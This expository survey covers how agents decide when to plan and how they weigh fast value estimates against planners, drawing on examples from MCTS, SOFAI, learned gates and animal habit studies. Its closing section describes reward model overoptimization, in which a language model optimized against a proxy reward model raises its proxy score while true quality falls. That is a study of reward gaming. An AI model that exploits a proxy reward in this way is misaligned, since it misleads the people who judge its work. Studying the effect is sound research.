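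### A speed and accuracy rule from the study of habits

Psychologists study a similar choice in animals. A rat that has just learned to press a lever for food stops pressing if the experimenter makes the food unpleasant. A rat that has had long training keeps pressing, at least at first. The usual explanation is that a slow goal-directed system, which predicts outcomes, controls behaviour early in training, and a fast habitual system, which stores values, takes over later.

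Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, explain the change with a rule close to Russell and Wefald's. In their model, the habitual system stores a probability distribution for the value of each action instead of a single number. Let $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ be the average values of the best and second-best actions. Learning that an action's true value is $q$ brings a gain of

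$$\text{Gain}(q) = \begin{cases} \max(0,\; Q_2 - q) & \text{if the action is the current favourite} \\ \max(0,\; q - Q_1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The gain is positive only if the favourite turns out to be worse than the runner-up, or another action turns out to be better than the favourite. Averaging it over the habitual system's distribution gives the action's value of perfect information, VPI. The animal deliberates about the action if

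$$\text{VPI} > \bar{R}\,\tau$$

where $\tau$ is the time deliberation takes and $\bar{R}$ is the average reward the animal has been earning per unit of time. The right side is the reward it could have collected instead of thinking.

In the first courier example, the courtyard's VPI is 0.06. If the robot earns an average of 0.02 per minute, it gives up 0.04 by planning for two minutes, so planning is worthwhile. If it earns 0.04 per minute, it gives up 0.08 and should act on its estimate instead. An agent should therefore plan less when it is earning rewards quickly.

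Keramati and colleagues simulated the lever experiment with 40 and with 240 training trials. After 40 trials, the value distributions for pressing the lever and going straight to the food tray still overlapped, so the simulated animal deliberated and responded to the change in the food at once. After 240 trials, the distributions had separated and VPI had fallen below the expected reward given up by deliberating, so the animal kept pressing. It deliberated again only after a run of trials without food had lowered $\bar{R}$ and brought the two values closer together.

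The rule also explains why rats with two levers that deliver different foods of equal value stay sensitive to a change in one food even after long training. The value distributions for the two levers never separate, so VPI stays high. An earlier model by Daw and colleagues compares how uncertain the two systems' estimates are, but it always runs both systems, so it saves no time on well-practised choices.

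Keramati and colleagues assume that deliberation always returns the true values. They acknowledge that this assumption fails early in a new task, when the planner's estimates may be no more accurate than the habitual ones and deliberation only wastes time. An engineer who uses the rule with a learned world model faces the same problem, and should reduce the expected gain from planning to account for the model's errors.

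### A supervisor that accepts or rejects the fast answer

SOFAI, short for "slow and fast AI", uses a separate supervising module to decide when to plan. *Fast and Slow Planning* (Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues, 2023) presents a version for planning problems such as rearranging stacks of blocks. Its fast solver either reuses the plan from the most similar problem in memory or calls Plansformer, a language model that writes a whole plan in one go. Its slow solver is a conventional search program.

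The fast solver always runs first and returns a plan with a confidence score. If the system has solved at least 20 problems of the same type, the supervisor multiplies that score by the fast solver's average past success. If the result is at least 0.6, the supervisor checks the plan and uses it if the plan achieves at least half of the goals.

Otherwise the supervisor estimates the cost of the slow solver as the time it usually needs on problems of similar difficulty, divided by the time left. If the cost is above 1, there isn't enough time, and the supervisor tries the fast plan. If there is enough time, a fast plan that achieves less than half of the goals leads straight to the slow solver. For a better plan, which achieves a fraction $C$ of the goals, the supervisor calls the slow solver if

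$$1 - 0.4 \times \text{cost} > C \times \text{past success}$$

Suppose the slow solver is expected to need 30 of the remaining 60 seconds. That fraction is 0.5, and the left side of the inequality is 0.8. With a past success of 0.9, a fast plan that achieves 70% of the goals scores 0.63. This is below 0.8, so the supervisor calls the slow solver. A fast plan that achieves every goal scores 0.9, so the supervisor accepts it.

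On 700 block problems with a limit of 60 seconds each, the slow solver alone solved 586 and SOFAI with Plansformer solved 671, though SOFAI took longer on average (18.7 seconds against 12.3). On 240 harder problems, which involve what several agents know about each other, the slow solver solved 149 with a limit of 90 seconds each. SOFAI with a memory of earlier plans solved 222 and cut the average time from 42.7 to 14.5 seconds.

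These figures are weaker evidence for the gate than they seem, because a plan counted as "solving" a problem if it achieved at least half of the goals. A version that picked a past plan at random still solved 181 of the harder problems, 32 more than the slow solver, so part of the gain comes from accepting partial solutions. Fabiano and colleagues also did not test the fast solver alone. With Plansformer, the system used the fast answer 626 times out of 700, so Plansformer might have done nearly as well without a supervisor.

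### Learning from disagreement

In *When to Plan* (July 2026), Labiosa and Hanna used reinforcement learning to train the gate that decides when to plan, and compared it with always planning and never planning. Their agent's reactive policy consists of four neural networks that learned to imitate a planner on half of the tasks, and it often fails on the other half. The planner searches an exact model of the environment for a short, medium or long sequence of actions, and the agent carries out the whole sequence before the gate decides again.

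The gate receives an uncertainty score, the distance to the goal and its own previous choice, each for the last four decisions. It doesn't observe the environment directly, because it would then be as unreliable in unfamiliar states as the reactive policy. For continuous actions, the uncertainty score is the variance among the four networks' proposed actions. For discrete actions, it is the entropy of the networks' averaged probabilities, which is high if the networks give high probability to different actions or if each one spreads its probability over several actions.

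Every action takes one unit of time, and computing a plan of $k$ actions takes another $0.5k$ units. Ten planned actions therefore take 15 units, so planning saves time only if the reactive policy would need more than 15 actions to get as far. The table gives the average time per task, including planning.

| Task | Learned gate | Always react | Always plan, best length | Gate's decisions to react |
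|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push boxes onto targets | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 | 44% |
| Fetch a key and open a door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 | 24% |
| Move a robot arm past obstacles | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 | 77% |
| Cross a maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 51% |
| Steer around objects | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 | 20% |

The gate performed best on all five tasks, by a wide margin on two and narrowly on the door and steering tasks. Without the uncertainty score, its average time rose from 24.1 to 36.8, mostly because of the box task, where one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Without the history, it rose to 43.5. The history shows whether the agent is getting closer to its goal, and Labiosa and Hanna saw the gate switch to planning when the reactive policy got stuck against an object.

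In another experiment on three of the tasks, the reactive networks kept learning from the planner's actions. As their uncertainty fell, the gate gradually stopped calling the planner. All these results depend on a planner with a perfect world model. With a learned model, a state unfamiliar to the reactive policy may also be unfamiliar to the planner.

### A language model that decides for itself

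Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, dispense with a separate gate. A single language model reads the situation and writes either an action or a new plan followed by an action. If it writes no plan, it continues with the old one. Paglieri and colleagues define the benefit of a new plan as the expected rise in value over keeping the old one, and its cost as

$$C_{\text{plan}} = C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}$$

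The first term is the compute used to write the plan. The second is the time lost if the environment changes during planning, which was zero in the paper's turn-based games. The third is the harm done by changing plans too often, which grows as the agent plans more often and shrinks as its plans improve. The model never calculates these terms. Reinforcement learning is meant to teach it the trade-off through rewards.

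The main tests used Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. An untrained model told to plan only when necessary usually planned at every step or never. Paglieri and colleagues therefore had a 70-billion-parameter model play 1,024 games, writing plans at varied intervals. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate it, then trained the smaller model further with reinforcement learning.

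| Model and training | When it plans | Reward | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, no extra training | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| | Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8 billion, reinforcement learning only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| | When it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| 8 billion, imitation then reinforcement learning | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

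The small model that had seen examples of planning slightly beat the large model's best score, using 85% fewer tokens. Without the examples, the small model did worse when it was free to plan. The comparison with planning at every step covers only untrained models, so it doesn't show how well a small model trained to plan at every step would have done.

The formula for penalizing planning also had little to do with the result. Early penalties for frequent planning and other faults often led the model to stop planning entirely, so Paglieri and colleagues removed them and relied on the game's rewards instead. In a later test, penalizing each token of a plan made plans rarer and shorter but hardly changed the score. They suggest that a well-trained model comes to do much of the planning as part of its ordinary choice of actions.

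### Why planning too often can hurt

For the large model, planning at every step gave a lower reward than planning every four steps, even before subtracting any penalty for tokens. With exact values and a correct world model, more frequent planning could not lower the reward, because the agent would replace its plan only with one at least as good. But a language model's plans are noisy, and each new one may change the agent's course.

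Suppose an agent is in a corridor with identical exits five steps away in either direction. If it picks an exit and sticks to it, it gets out in five steps. If it replans after every step, and its planning is too noisy for it to tell which exit is now closer, it wanders at random and needs 25 steps on average. Each plan is reasonable by itself, but the agent loses time by abandoning plans before finishing them.

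Paglieri and colleagues looked for this behaviour in a task where the agent explores a partly hidden network of nodes to find a target. The large model backtracked most, returning to the node it had just left, when it planned at every step. It also reached the target less often than when it planned less frequently. It backtracked a lot when it never planned, too, because it had no plan to stick to. They suspect that the accumulated earlier text also distracts the model from what matters now.

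The best frequency depends on the model and the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, did best in the same network when it never planned or planned about once, at the start. Planning too rarely also causes problems, because plans go out of date. When Labiosa and Hanna added a little random noise to the agent's movements, the share of long plans fell from roughly 20% to 5%, because the agent could not correct its course partway through a long plan.

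### How hard the gain is to predict

Any gate needs some forecast of how much planning will help in the case at hand. *SearchHorizonBench* (Ning, Li and Kong, October 2026) measures how well agents can make such a forecast when deciding whether to answer a question from the information they have or search the web further first. Like planning, a web search uses computation that may not change the agent's answer.

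Ning and colleagues ran an agent several times from the same starting point, both with and without searching. For example, when asked for the birthplace of the poet Leonard Nathan, the agent was right in one of four attempts without searching and in all four with it. Across 1,632 test questions, searching raised the chance of a correct answer by an average of 5.7 percentage points, but the standard deviation of the gain across questions was 21.4 points after correcting for chance differences between runs.

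They then tried to predict these gains from past results. The best method explained 1.5% of the variation, but it used question-type labels that a working agent would not have. Without those labels, the best method explained 0.1%. The language model's own forecasts, made without a chain of reasoning, had an error 69% larger than always guessing the average gain. Raising the number of training questions from 20 to 1,100 brought the best result in that experiment to 0.7% of the variation, which is indistinguishable from zero.

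The same data did help predict whether the agent would answer correctly. The mean squared error of those forecasts fell from 0.2145 to 0.1797, and 99.9% of the improvement came from better estimates of how hard each question was. But difficulty is a poor guide to how much planning will help. An agent may fail one question with or without web access, yet answer another that looks just as hard after a single search. A gate that triggers planning whenever success looks unlikely will therefore waste much of that planning on questions the agent can't answer either way.

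A good forecast of when to plan would be useful. Ning and colleagues scored each policy by its accuracy, minus half a percentage point per thousand tokens used. A selector that could see two trial runs of each option, without their tokens being counted, scored 2.49 points higher than the best fixed policy. A real agent's trial runs do count toward its token use. One practical rule had the agent answer twice without searching, keep the answer if the two agreed, and search if they didn't. They agreed 65% of the time, which saved 3,451 tokens per question compared with always searching. The two trial answers used up 2,210 of those tokens and accuracy fell by 1.87 points, so the rule scored 1.25 points lower overall than always searching.

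The predictors were fairly simple, and someone may still find a better one. Retrieval also adds new facts, whereas lookahead works out the consequences of information the agent already has, so the gain from planning could be easier to predict in some settings. Labiosa and Hanna's gate worked well, but in their tasks the planner was always reliable and the reactive policy had known gaps, which made the gain much easier to see.

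### Confident errors

The value of computation depends on how likely the fast estimate is to be wrong, and a gate usually has to get that likelihood from the fast part itself. Keramati and colleagues state that their rule calculates the benefit of deliberation from the habitual system alone. This reduces the computation needed but makes the rule circular. If the fast part's estimate is wrong but has low uncertainty, the gate calculates no benefit from planning, and the planner that could have found the error never runs. For example, an overtrained rat presses the lever for food it no longer wants because its habitual estimates are out of date but have low uncertainty.

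The courier robot makes the same mistake on the day of the locked door if its value estimates are 0.6 for the corridor and 0.5 for the courtyard, with no uncertainty in either. It then calculates that planning has zero value. In the earlier example, the planner's estimates were 0.4 for the corridor and 0.7 for the courtyard. If those estimates are right, planning would have raised the robot's chance of success by 0.3. KataGo also estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% while its ring of stones is in danger, so a gate that relied on this estimate would cut the search short.

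Using several networks doesn't remove the problem if they learned from the same data, because they can all make the same mistake. If all four of Labiosa and Hanna's networks give 97% probability to the same wrong push, the uncertainty score is about 0.13, the same as if the push were right. An even split between two pushes would give 0.69. Asking one model twice has the same weakness, and in Ning and colleagues' test some of the matching answers were wrong.

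A gate can catch a confident error only if it has evidence other than that confidence. SOFAI's supervisor checks how many goals the fast plan would achieve, which works because checking a block-stacking plan is far easier than finding one. Labiosa and Hanna's gate uses the agent's history, which shows when it has stopped making progress. In Keramati and colleagues' model, falling reward eventually restarts deliberation. Both of the latter signals appear only after the error has hurt performance, which is too late if the error can't be undone, as when a box is stuck in a corner.

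An engineer could also have the agent plan in a small random share of cases where the gate would skip planning, and record how often the plan changes the decision. SOFAI randomizes in the opposite direction. When the fast solver's confidence is too low and there is time to run the slow one, the supervisor still tries the fast plan 4% of the time, to build up experience with it.

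## Which answer prevails when the estimate and the plan disagree

After an agent plans, its value estimate and its plan may favor different actions. On the day the door is locked, the courier robot's evaluator scores the corridor 0.6 and the courtyard 0.5, while its planner scores them 0.4 and 0.7. The robot can take only one route, so it needs an arbitration rule. Most designs use one of four rules: the agent always follows the planner, lets the evaluator veto a plan, follows whichever part is more certain, or averages the two answers, weighted by how reliable each part has been.

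### Obeying the plan or vetoing it

The simplest rule ignores the fast estimate as soon as a plan exists:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a Q_{\text{plan}}(s,a)$$

When the plan prevails, the agent takes the action with the highest $Q_{\text{plan}}$, the value the planner calculates for each action. Shannon's chess machine works this way, and so do most robots that use model predictive control. The evaluator still scores the leaves, where the search stops, but the agent ignores its scores for the current options, so the courier robot follows its plan through the courtyard. The rule fails when the planner reaches states where its leaf values or its world model are inaccurate, as MuZero did in *On the role of planning* when it searched without its prior.

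A veto protects against this by limiting the planner to actions that the fast part considers reasonable:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a:\,P(a)\,\ge\,\varepsilon} Q_{\text{plan}}(s,a)$$

$P$ is the prior, or any other fast score, and $\varepsilon$ is the lowest score allowed. In the strategy-game agent that Lam and colleagues studied, the action ranker applies this veto by discarding most actions before the search starts. The danger is that a veto can rule out the best action. If the courier robot's evaluator could veto any route it scored below 0.55, the robot would have to take the corridor and would find the door locked.

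A veto can even make planning worse than not planning. In *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel*, Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) give an example with three moves, which have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and true values of 0, 0 and 1. An agent that examines only the two most probable moves always gets 0, even though it evaluates both correctly. An agent that sampled a move from the prior without searching would average 0.2.

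### The compromise inside tree search

AlphaZero's tree search uses its selection rule to weigh the fast answer, which is the prior, against the planner's answer, which is the average value $Q$ of each move. In the earlier example, move A had a prior of 0.8 and a value of 0.3, move B had a prior of 0.2 and a value of 0.6, and $c$ was 1.5. After eight simulations, A had six visits and B had two, so the program would have played A, the worse move.

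To find when B catches up, note that each visit to a move lowers that move's bonus, so the search tends to keep the two scores level. Setting the scores equal, with $N/2$ visits to each move, gives

$$0.3 + \frac{1.5 \times 0.8\sqrt{N}}{1+N/2} = 0.6 + \frac{1.5 \times 0.2\sqrt{N}}{1+N/2}$$

Moving both bonuses to one side leaves $0.9\sqrt{N} = 0.3\,(1+N/2)$, which simplifies to

$$N - 6\sqrt{N} + 2 = 0$$

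The solution is $\sqrt{N} = 3+\sqrt{7} \approx 5.65$, so $N$ is about 32. Applying the selection rule one simulation at a time gives the same result. After 32 simulations each move has 16 visits, and the 33rd puts B ahead for the first time.

A smaller difference in value takes much longer to overcome the prior. If B were worth 0.4 instead of 0.6, the same calculation would give 320 simulations. A very low prior adds a further delay, because the search has to try B before it can learn what B is worth. With priors of 0.99 and 0.01, and B worth 0.6 again, the search first tries B after about 580 simulations. B then gets every visit but needs about 580 of them to match A's visit count, so a search of 800 simulations would still play A.

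Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed what this process approximates. Let $y$ be a set of probabilities for the moves. The visit shares move towards the $y$ that maximises

$$\sum_a Q_a\,y_a \;-\; \lambda_N \sum_a P_a \log\frac{P_a}{y_a}, \qquad \lambda_N = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of moves. The first sum is the expected value of choosing a move with probabilities $y$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when $y$ equals the prior and grows as $y$ departs from it. Tree search therefore maximises value minus a penalty for leaving the prior, and the weight of the penalty, $\lambda_N$, shrinks as the search continues. Each simulation goes to the move for which one more visit would raise this total fastest.

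| Simulations | Penalty weight | Best share for A | Best share for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.42 | 64% | 36% |
| 32 | 0.25 | 50% | 50% |
| 800 | 0.05 | 14% | 86% |

With few simulations, the visit shares can be far from this optimum. If the optimum stays fixed during the search, the error in any move's share is at most $(|A|-1)/(|A|+N)$, counting one extra visit for every move. This bound is 0.1 for two moves and eight simulations, but 0.88 for the 362 possible moves of full-size Go and 50 simulations, which guarantees almost nothing. When the search finds a strong reply deep in the tree, the move's value changes at once, but its share of the visits takes many more simulations to adjust. Grill and colleagues therefore calculated the optimum directly from the searched values and used it instead of the visit shares. This version outperformed the original on Atari games and continuous control,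 and it was much less sensitive to the number of simulations.

The penalty weight depends on how many simulations the search has run, not on how accurate they were, so 800 simulations with a bad world model reduce the prior's influence as much as 800 with a perfect one.

### A guarantee with two simulations

Danihelka and colleagues wanted a search that would never do worse than its prior, however short it was. Their method, used in an agent called Gumbel MuZero, first draws a random number $g$ for each move from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the logarithm of the move's prior. Picking the move with the highest total is mathematically the same as drawing one move at random from the prior. The agent instead keeps the $n$ moves with the highest totals, evaluates each of them, and plays the one that maximises

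$$g(a) + \log P(a) + \sigma(Q(a))$$

where $\sigma$ is any function that increases with the value.

The candidates always include the move that the agent would have drawn from the prior without searching. Every other candidate starts with a lower total, so it can overtake that move only if its value is higher. The agent's choice is therefore at least as good as that move for every set of random numbers, and so also on average.

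In the three-move example, two candidates drawn this way include the best move 48.6% of the time. If $\sigma$ is steep enough for the agent to play that move whenever it is a candidate, the expected value is 0.486, compared with 0.2 for sampling from the prior and 0 for considering only the two most probable moves. In practice, $\sigma$ multiplies the value by the sum of 50 and the number of visits to the most visited move, so values count more as the search gets longer, as they do in AlphaZero.

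The guarantee holds only if the values are correct, which is not certain when they are learned. It also covers only improvement on the prior, so the agent may still miss the best move. In experiments on Go, chess and Atari, Gumbel MuZero matched the best existing results and did significantly better than earlier versions when it had few simulations. Danihelka and colleagues trained it on 9-by-9 Go with as few as two simulations per move.

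### Move 37

The best-known case of a search overriding its learned prior is move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's March 2016 match against Lee Sedol. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used, a figure that Envisioning's *Move 37* describes as the policy network's estimate of how likely a human was to play it. AlphaGo played the move and won the game. If it had rejected every move with an estimate below a threshold higher than 1 in 10,000, it could not have played move 37.

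The policy network's estimate of how likely a human was to play move 37 may have been accurate. The network had learned to predict human moves, whereas the search compared chances of winning, and a rare move can still be good. Move 37 is therefore evidence for letting a search override a forecast of human play. It is weaker evidence for letting a search override a value estimate, because AlphaGo's value network helped score the positions that led the search to the move.

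Lee Sedol's move 78 helped him win game four against AlphaGo. Google DeepMind put the probability of that move at 1 in 10,000, the same as for AlphaGo's move 37 two games earlier. The prior, AlphaGo's learned estimate of how likely each move is, also guides the search through the opponent's replies, so a reply with a prior of 0.0001 gets very few simulations. The search can then rate a position highly because it has barely examined the move that refutes it.

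### Trusting the more certain part

Tree search gives the planner more influence the longer it runs. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain compares how certain its two systems are. Each system estimates a value for every action and the uncertainty $\sigma$ of that value, and the more certain one supplies the number:

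$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} Q_{\text{plan}}(a) & \text{if } \sigma_{\text{plan}}(a) < \sigma_{\text{fast}}(a) \\ Q_{\text{fast}}(a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The chance of choosing an action is then proportional to its value.

The two systems' estimates are uncertain for different reasons. The planner uses experience efficiently, because one new fact about the task immediately changes the estimated value of every action it affects. But a real planner can't search everything, so Daw and colleagues add some noise to its estimate for each step of search. The fast system doesn't have this noise, because it only retrieves a stored value. However, it needs more experience, because temporal-difference learning carries new information back one state at a time.

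Like Keramati and colleagues' rule, this one reproduces the way overtrained rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. After long training in the simulation, the fast system had the more certain estimate for pressing the lever, which is two steps from the food, while the planner still had the more certain estimate for entering the food tray, which is one step away. Experiments with rats show the predicted difference between the two actions, although Daw and colleagues call the evidence on the tray less persuasive.

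Like a gate, this rule fails when a confident estimate is wrong. Suppose the courier robot's evaluator has an uncertainty of 0.02 for each route, and the planner has 0.1. The evaluator's estimates of 0.6 and 0.5 then prevail, and the robot walks into the locked door even though it has already found a better plan.

Choosing separately for each action whether to use the evaluator's score or the planner's can also produce a decision that neither supports. Suppose the evaluator scores the corridor 0.6 and the courtyard 0.5, and an optimistic planner scores them 0.75 and 0.65. Both rank the corridor higher. But if the evaluator is more certain about the corridor and the planner about the courtyard, the robot compares 0.6 with 0.65 and takes the courtyard. The planner's optimism raises both of its scores equally, so it affects the choice only when the robot uses just one of them.

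### Averaging by reliability

Averaging avoids a sudden switch from one source to the other:

$$Q(a) = (1-w)\,Q_{\text{fast}}(a) + w\,Q_{\text{plan}}(a)$$

For the courier robot, the averages are $0.6 - 0.2w$ for the corridor and $0.5 + 0.2w$ for the courtyard, so it takes the courtyard whenever the planner's weight $w$ is above 0.25.

People seem to combine the two systems in a similar way. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) reviews experiments with a two-stage task in which each first choice usually leads to one particular second stage and occasionally to another. When a choice leads to the unusual second stage and the person wins a reward there, a fast learner repeats the first choice because a reward followed it, while a planner switches because the other first choice leads to that stage more often. A mixture of the two strategies fits people's behaviour best, though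 the balance varies widely between individuals, and giving people a demanding second task makes the fast system dominate.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, tested what determines the weight given to each system. They measured each system's reliability by how often its predictions were wrong, using errors in predicted states for the planner and in predicted reward for the fast system. Twenty-four adults played a two-stage game for tokens whose cash value changed on every trial. In some blocks, each choice led to its usual next state 90% of the time, and in others the two possible states were equally likely. The second stage offered either two or four options.

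Kim and colleagues compared 117 versions of the weighting model. The version that best fitted people's choices gave the planner more weight in the complex task, although the researchers had expected more options to overwhelm the planner and push people towards the fast system. Random transitions lowered the planner's weight, and when the task was both complex and random, the fast system took over. These weights are inferred by fitting the model to people's choices. In brain scans of 22 of the participants, activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked the reliability of whichever system was more reliable at the time.

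The experiment also shows a weakness in using surprise to measure reliability. When two next states are equally likely, even a perfect world model predicts the wrong one half the time, so its measured reliability falls. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, a pure planner chose better than a pure fast learner in all four conditions. Falling back on the fast system may have saved people effort, but judging by these simulations, it didn't improve their choices.

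### Agents that copy the weighting

Two 2026 papers from overlapping groups in Italy build this kind of arbitration into simulated agents that search for a radio beacon. Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, give the full formulas. Each system keeps a count of its predictions and of how many were nearly right. If $n_0$ out of $n$ were nearly right, its reliability is

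$$\chi = \frac{n_0\,(n+1)}{n-n_0}, \qquad w = \frac{\chi_{\text{plan}}}{\chi_{\text{plan}}+\chi_{\text{fast}}}$$

The planner scores 44 with 8 good predictions out of 10, and the fast system scores 11 with 5 out of 10. This makes $w$ 0.8, so the courier robot's averages become 0.44 for the corridor and 0.66 for the courtyard. The score rises steeply as accuracy approaches 100%. A system that is right 99 times in 100 gets 92% of the weight against one that is right 90 times in 100, so the average can come close to the more accurate system's estimate.

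Shan and colleagues tested four agents on a 24-by-36 grid and averaged the results over 40 runs. The full design also has a component that attracts agents to doorways and repels them from areas without GPS. It settled on a stable policy after about 200 episodes, sooner than the versions that lacked one or more components. The planner's weight rose during training but levelled off lower in the full design. They attribute this lower level to more reliable fast values.

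These results are weak evidence about the arbitration rule itself, because no version used a fixed weight for comparison. The "planner" replays two remembered transitions after each real step to update a second table of values, rather than looking ahead before acting, so the rule averages two sets of stored estimates. The formulas also apply the same error threshold to both systems, although their errors have different scales. A wrong prediction of the next cell can be off by only a cell or two, under 4% of the longest distance on the grid, while reaching the goal is worth 100 points of reward. Depending on the threshold, the planner may look reliable simply because its errors are small numbers.

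Guidi, Shan and colleagues (2026) ran an earlier version 60 times on a grid of the same size. Their paper, *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents*, describes the arbitration but doesn't test it separately. Neither group has tried the method on physical robots.

### Systems that cooperate

Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, argue that habits and goal-directed control each do part of the work of choosing an action, rather than producing two complete answers that compete, as the discussion so far has assumed. In their model, the situation triggers a habitual action, the animal recalls what that action leads to, and the value of that outcome either releases the action or blocks it. The predicted outcome can therefore veto the fast proposal, whereas Lam and colleagues' ranker vetoes options before the planner can consider them.

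The evidence includes an experiment in which rats learned to alternate between two actions, each of which earned a different food. After the rats had stopped responding, the experimenters gave them the first action's food for free. The rats resumed the second action, which had always come next in training, although they should have resumed the first if they were pursuing its food as a goal. They did this even when the free food had lost its value. But when the food that an action earned had lost its value, they performed that action less vigorously. The free food thus acted as a cue that selected the action, while the value of the action's own outcome affected how vigorously they performed it.

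Balleine and Dezfouli add that nobody knows whether the brain has an arbitrator. A habit may be fast enough to finish before planning begins, and behaviour that ignores a change in value may come from a faulty planner rather than a habit. Dolan and Dayan also describe a form of cooperation over time, in which the planner trains the fast system. AlphaZero combines both forms of cooperation, so many disagreements disappear before the next game.

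### Finding the cause of a disagreement

An arbitration rule settles what the agent does now, but a disagreement may also reveal a fault that the designer can repair. The evaluator's value may be wrong, the world model may be wrong, or the search may have stopped too early. (Both numbers may also be right but describe different policies, as with the courtyard's 0.5 and 0.7.)

Too little search is the easiest problem to test for. The designer keeps the world model and the evaluator fixed and runs more simulations. In the two-move example, the choice changes from A to B between 8 and 33 simulations, so 8 were too few. Even without the longer run, a mismatch between the most visited move and the move with the highest value is a warning sign. A choice that stays the same may still be wrong, because the value estimates at every leaf may contain the same error, as with KataGo's rings of stones.

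The designer can test the world model by replaying recorded actions through it and comparing its predictions with what happened. If the environment is random, the designer has to compare frequencies. When the model gives the loading ramp a 60% chance of being open, the ramp should be open on about 60 of every 100 such days, and finding it closed on one day doesn't show that the model is wrong.

The designer needs to test a value estimate against real outcomes by starting the agent in the same state many times, letting it follow the policy that the estimate is supposed to describe, and averaging the returns. If the true chance of success is 0.4, a hundred runs give an average with a standard error of about 0.05, which is enough to reject an estimate of 0.6. The leaf values need the same test because the planner's answer depends on them.

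Sometimes the designer can find a fault without knowing the right answer. Lam and colleagues let developers write rules that the search tree should never break. They assume that the planning algorithm is sound, so any mistake must come from a learned part. In their game, armies advance along two lanes towards the enemy's bases. A base can never regain health, so a predicted increase points to a fault in the world model. Swapping the two lanes should not change the estimated chance of winning, so a large change points to a fault in the value function. AI researchers who tried the tool found previously unknown flaws, but such rules catch only the kinds of error that someone has anticipated.

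For the courier robot, a longer search still gives the corridor a low value, and checking the door confirms that the world model is right. So the evaluator's 0.6 is wrong, and the fix is to retrain the evaluator with the door schedule as an input. Giving the planner more weight would get the robot through the courtyard today, but the evaluator would still overrate any locked corridor at the end of a plan.

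## How planners exploit errors in the value estimate

If an evaluator badly overrates one option in a hundred, an agent that picks at random will seldom choose that option, but a planner that scores all hundred and takes the best probably will. This bias toward overrated options affects every planner that chooses by an imperfect score, and Dalal and colleagues found that it can limit how wide a beam search should be.

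### The optimizer's curse

Suppose 10 options are equally good, and the evaluator's score for each contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors average zero, so no option's score is biased. But the highest of the 10 scores is too high by 0.15 on average, and the highest of 100 would be too high by 0.25. (These are half the expected gap between the highest and lowest of that many normal draws, which *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives as 3.078 standard deviations for 10 draws and 5.015 for 100.)

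*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in people who rank projects by estimated value and are then disappointed by the winner. The disappointment is largest when the options are nearly equal. According to a 2007 correction to the paper, the average disappointment when choosing among three equal options is 0.85 standard deviations of the error. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the disappointment is 0.54 and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%.

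The remedy, which *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains, is to treat each score as evidence and combine it with what one expected beforehand. If the true values of the options are normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and the errors have standard deviation $\sigma$, the best estimate of an option's value is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\text{score} - m)$$

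If the true values have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the errors also have a standard deviation of 0.1, a score of 0.7 is corrected to 0.6. When every option has the same error spread, this correction makes the forecast more accurate but doesn't change the choice, because the options stay in the same order. The correction can change the choice when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose option A scores 0.70 with an error spread of 0.2 and option B scores 0.65 with an error spread of 0.05. The corrected values are 0.54 for A and 0.62 for B, so the agent should choose B.

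Even with the curse, comparing more options raises the true value of the choice under these assumptions, because a higher score still means a better option on average. The gain is just smaller than the score suggests. If more search makes the results worse, as when beam search fell behind plain sampling in mathematics, there must be another problem too. The most commonly suspected cause is that search has moved to options the training data barely cover, where a high score may be unrelated to the true value.

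### Over-optimization curves

The standard measurements of this decline come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a cheap substitute for human judges and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the large one. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and later fell.

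They measured the amount of optimization by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized and the original language model. For best-of-N selection the divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so $d$ is 2.4 for 1,000 candidates and only 3.2 for 60,000. The change in true quality followed one formula for best-of-N and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

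The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at $d = \alpha/\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's formula using up to 1,000 candidates, then confirmed its predictions with up to 60,000.

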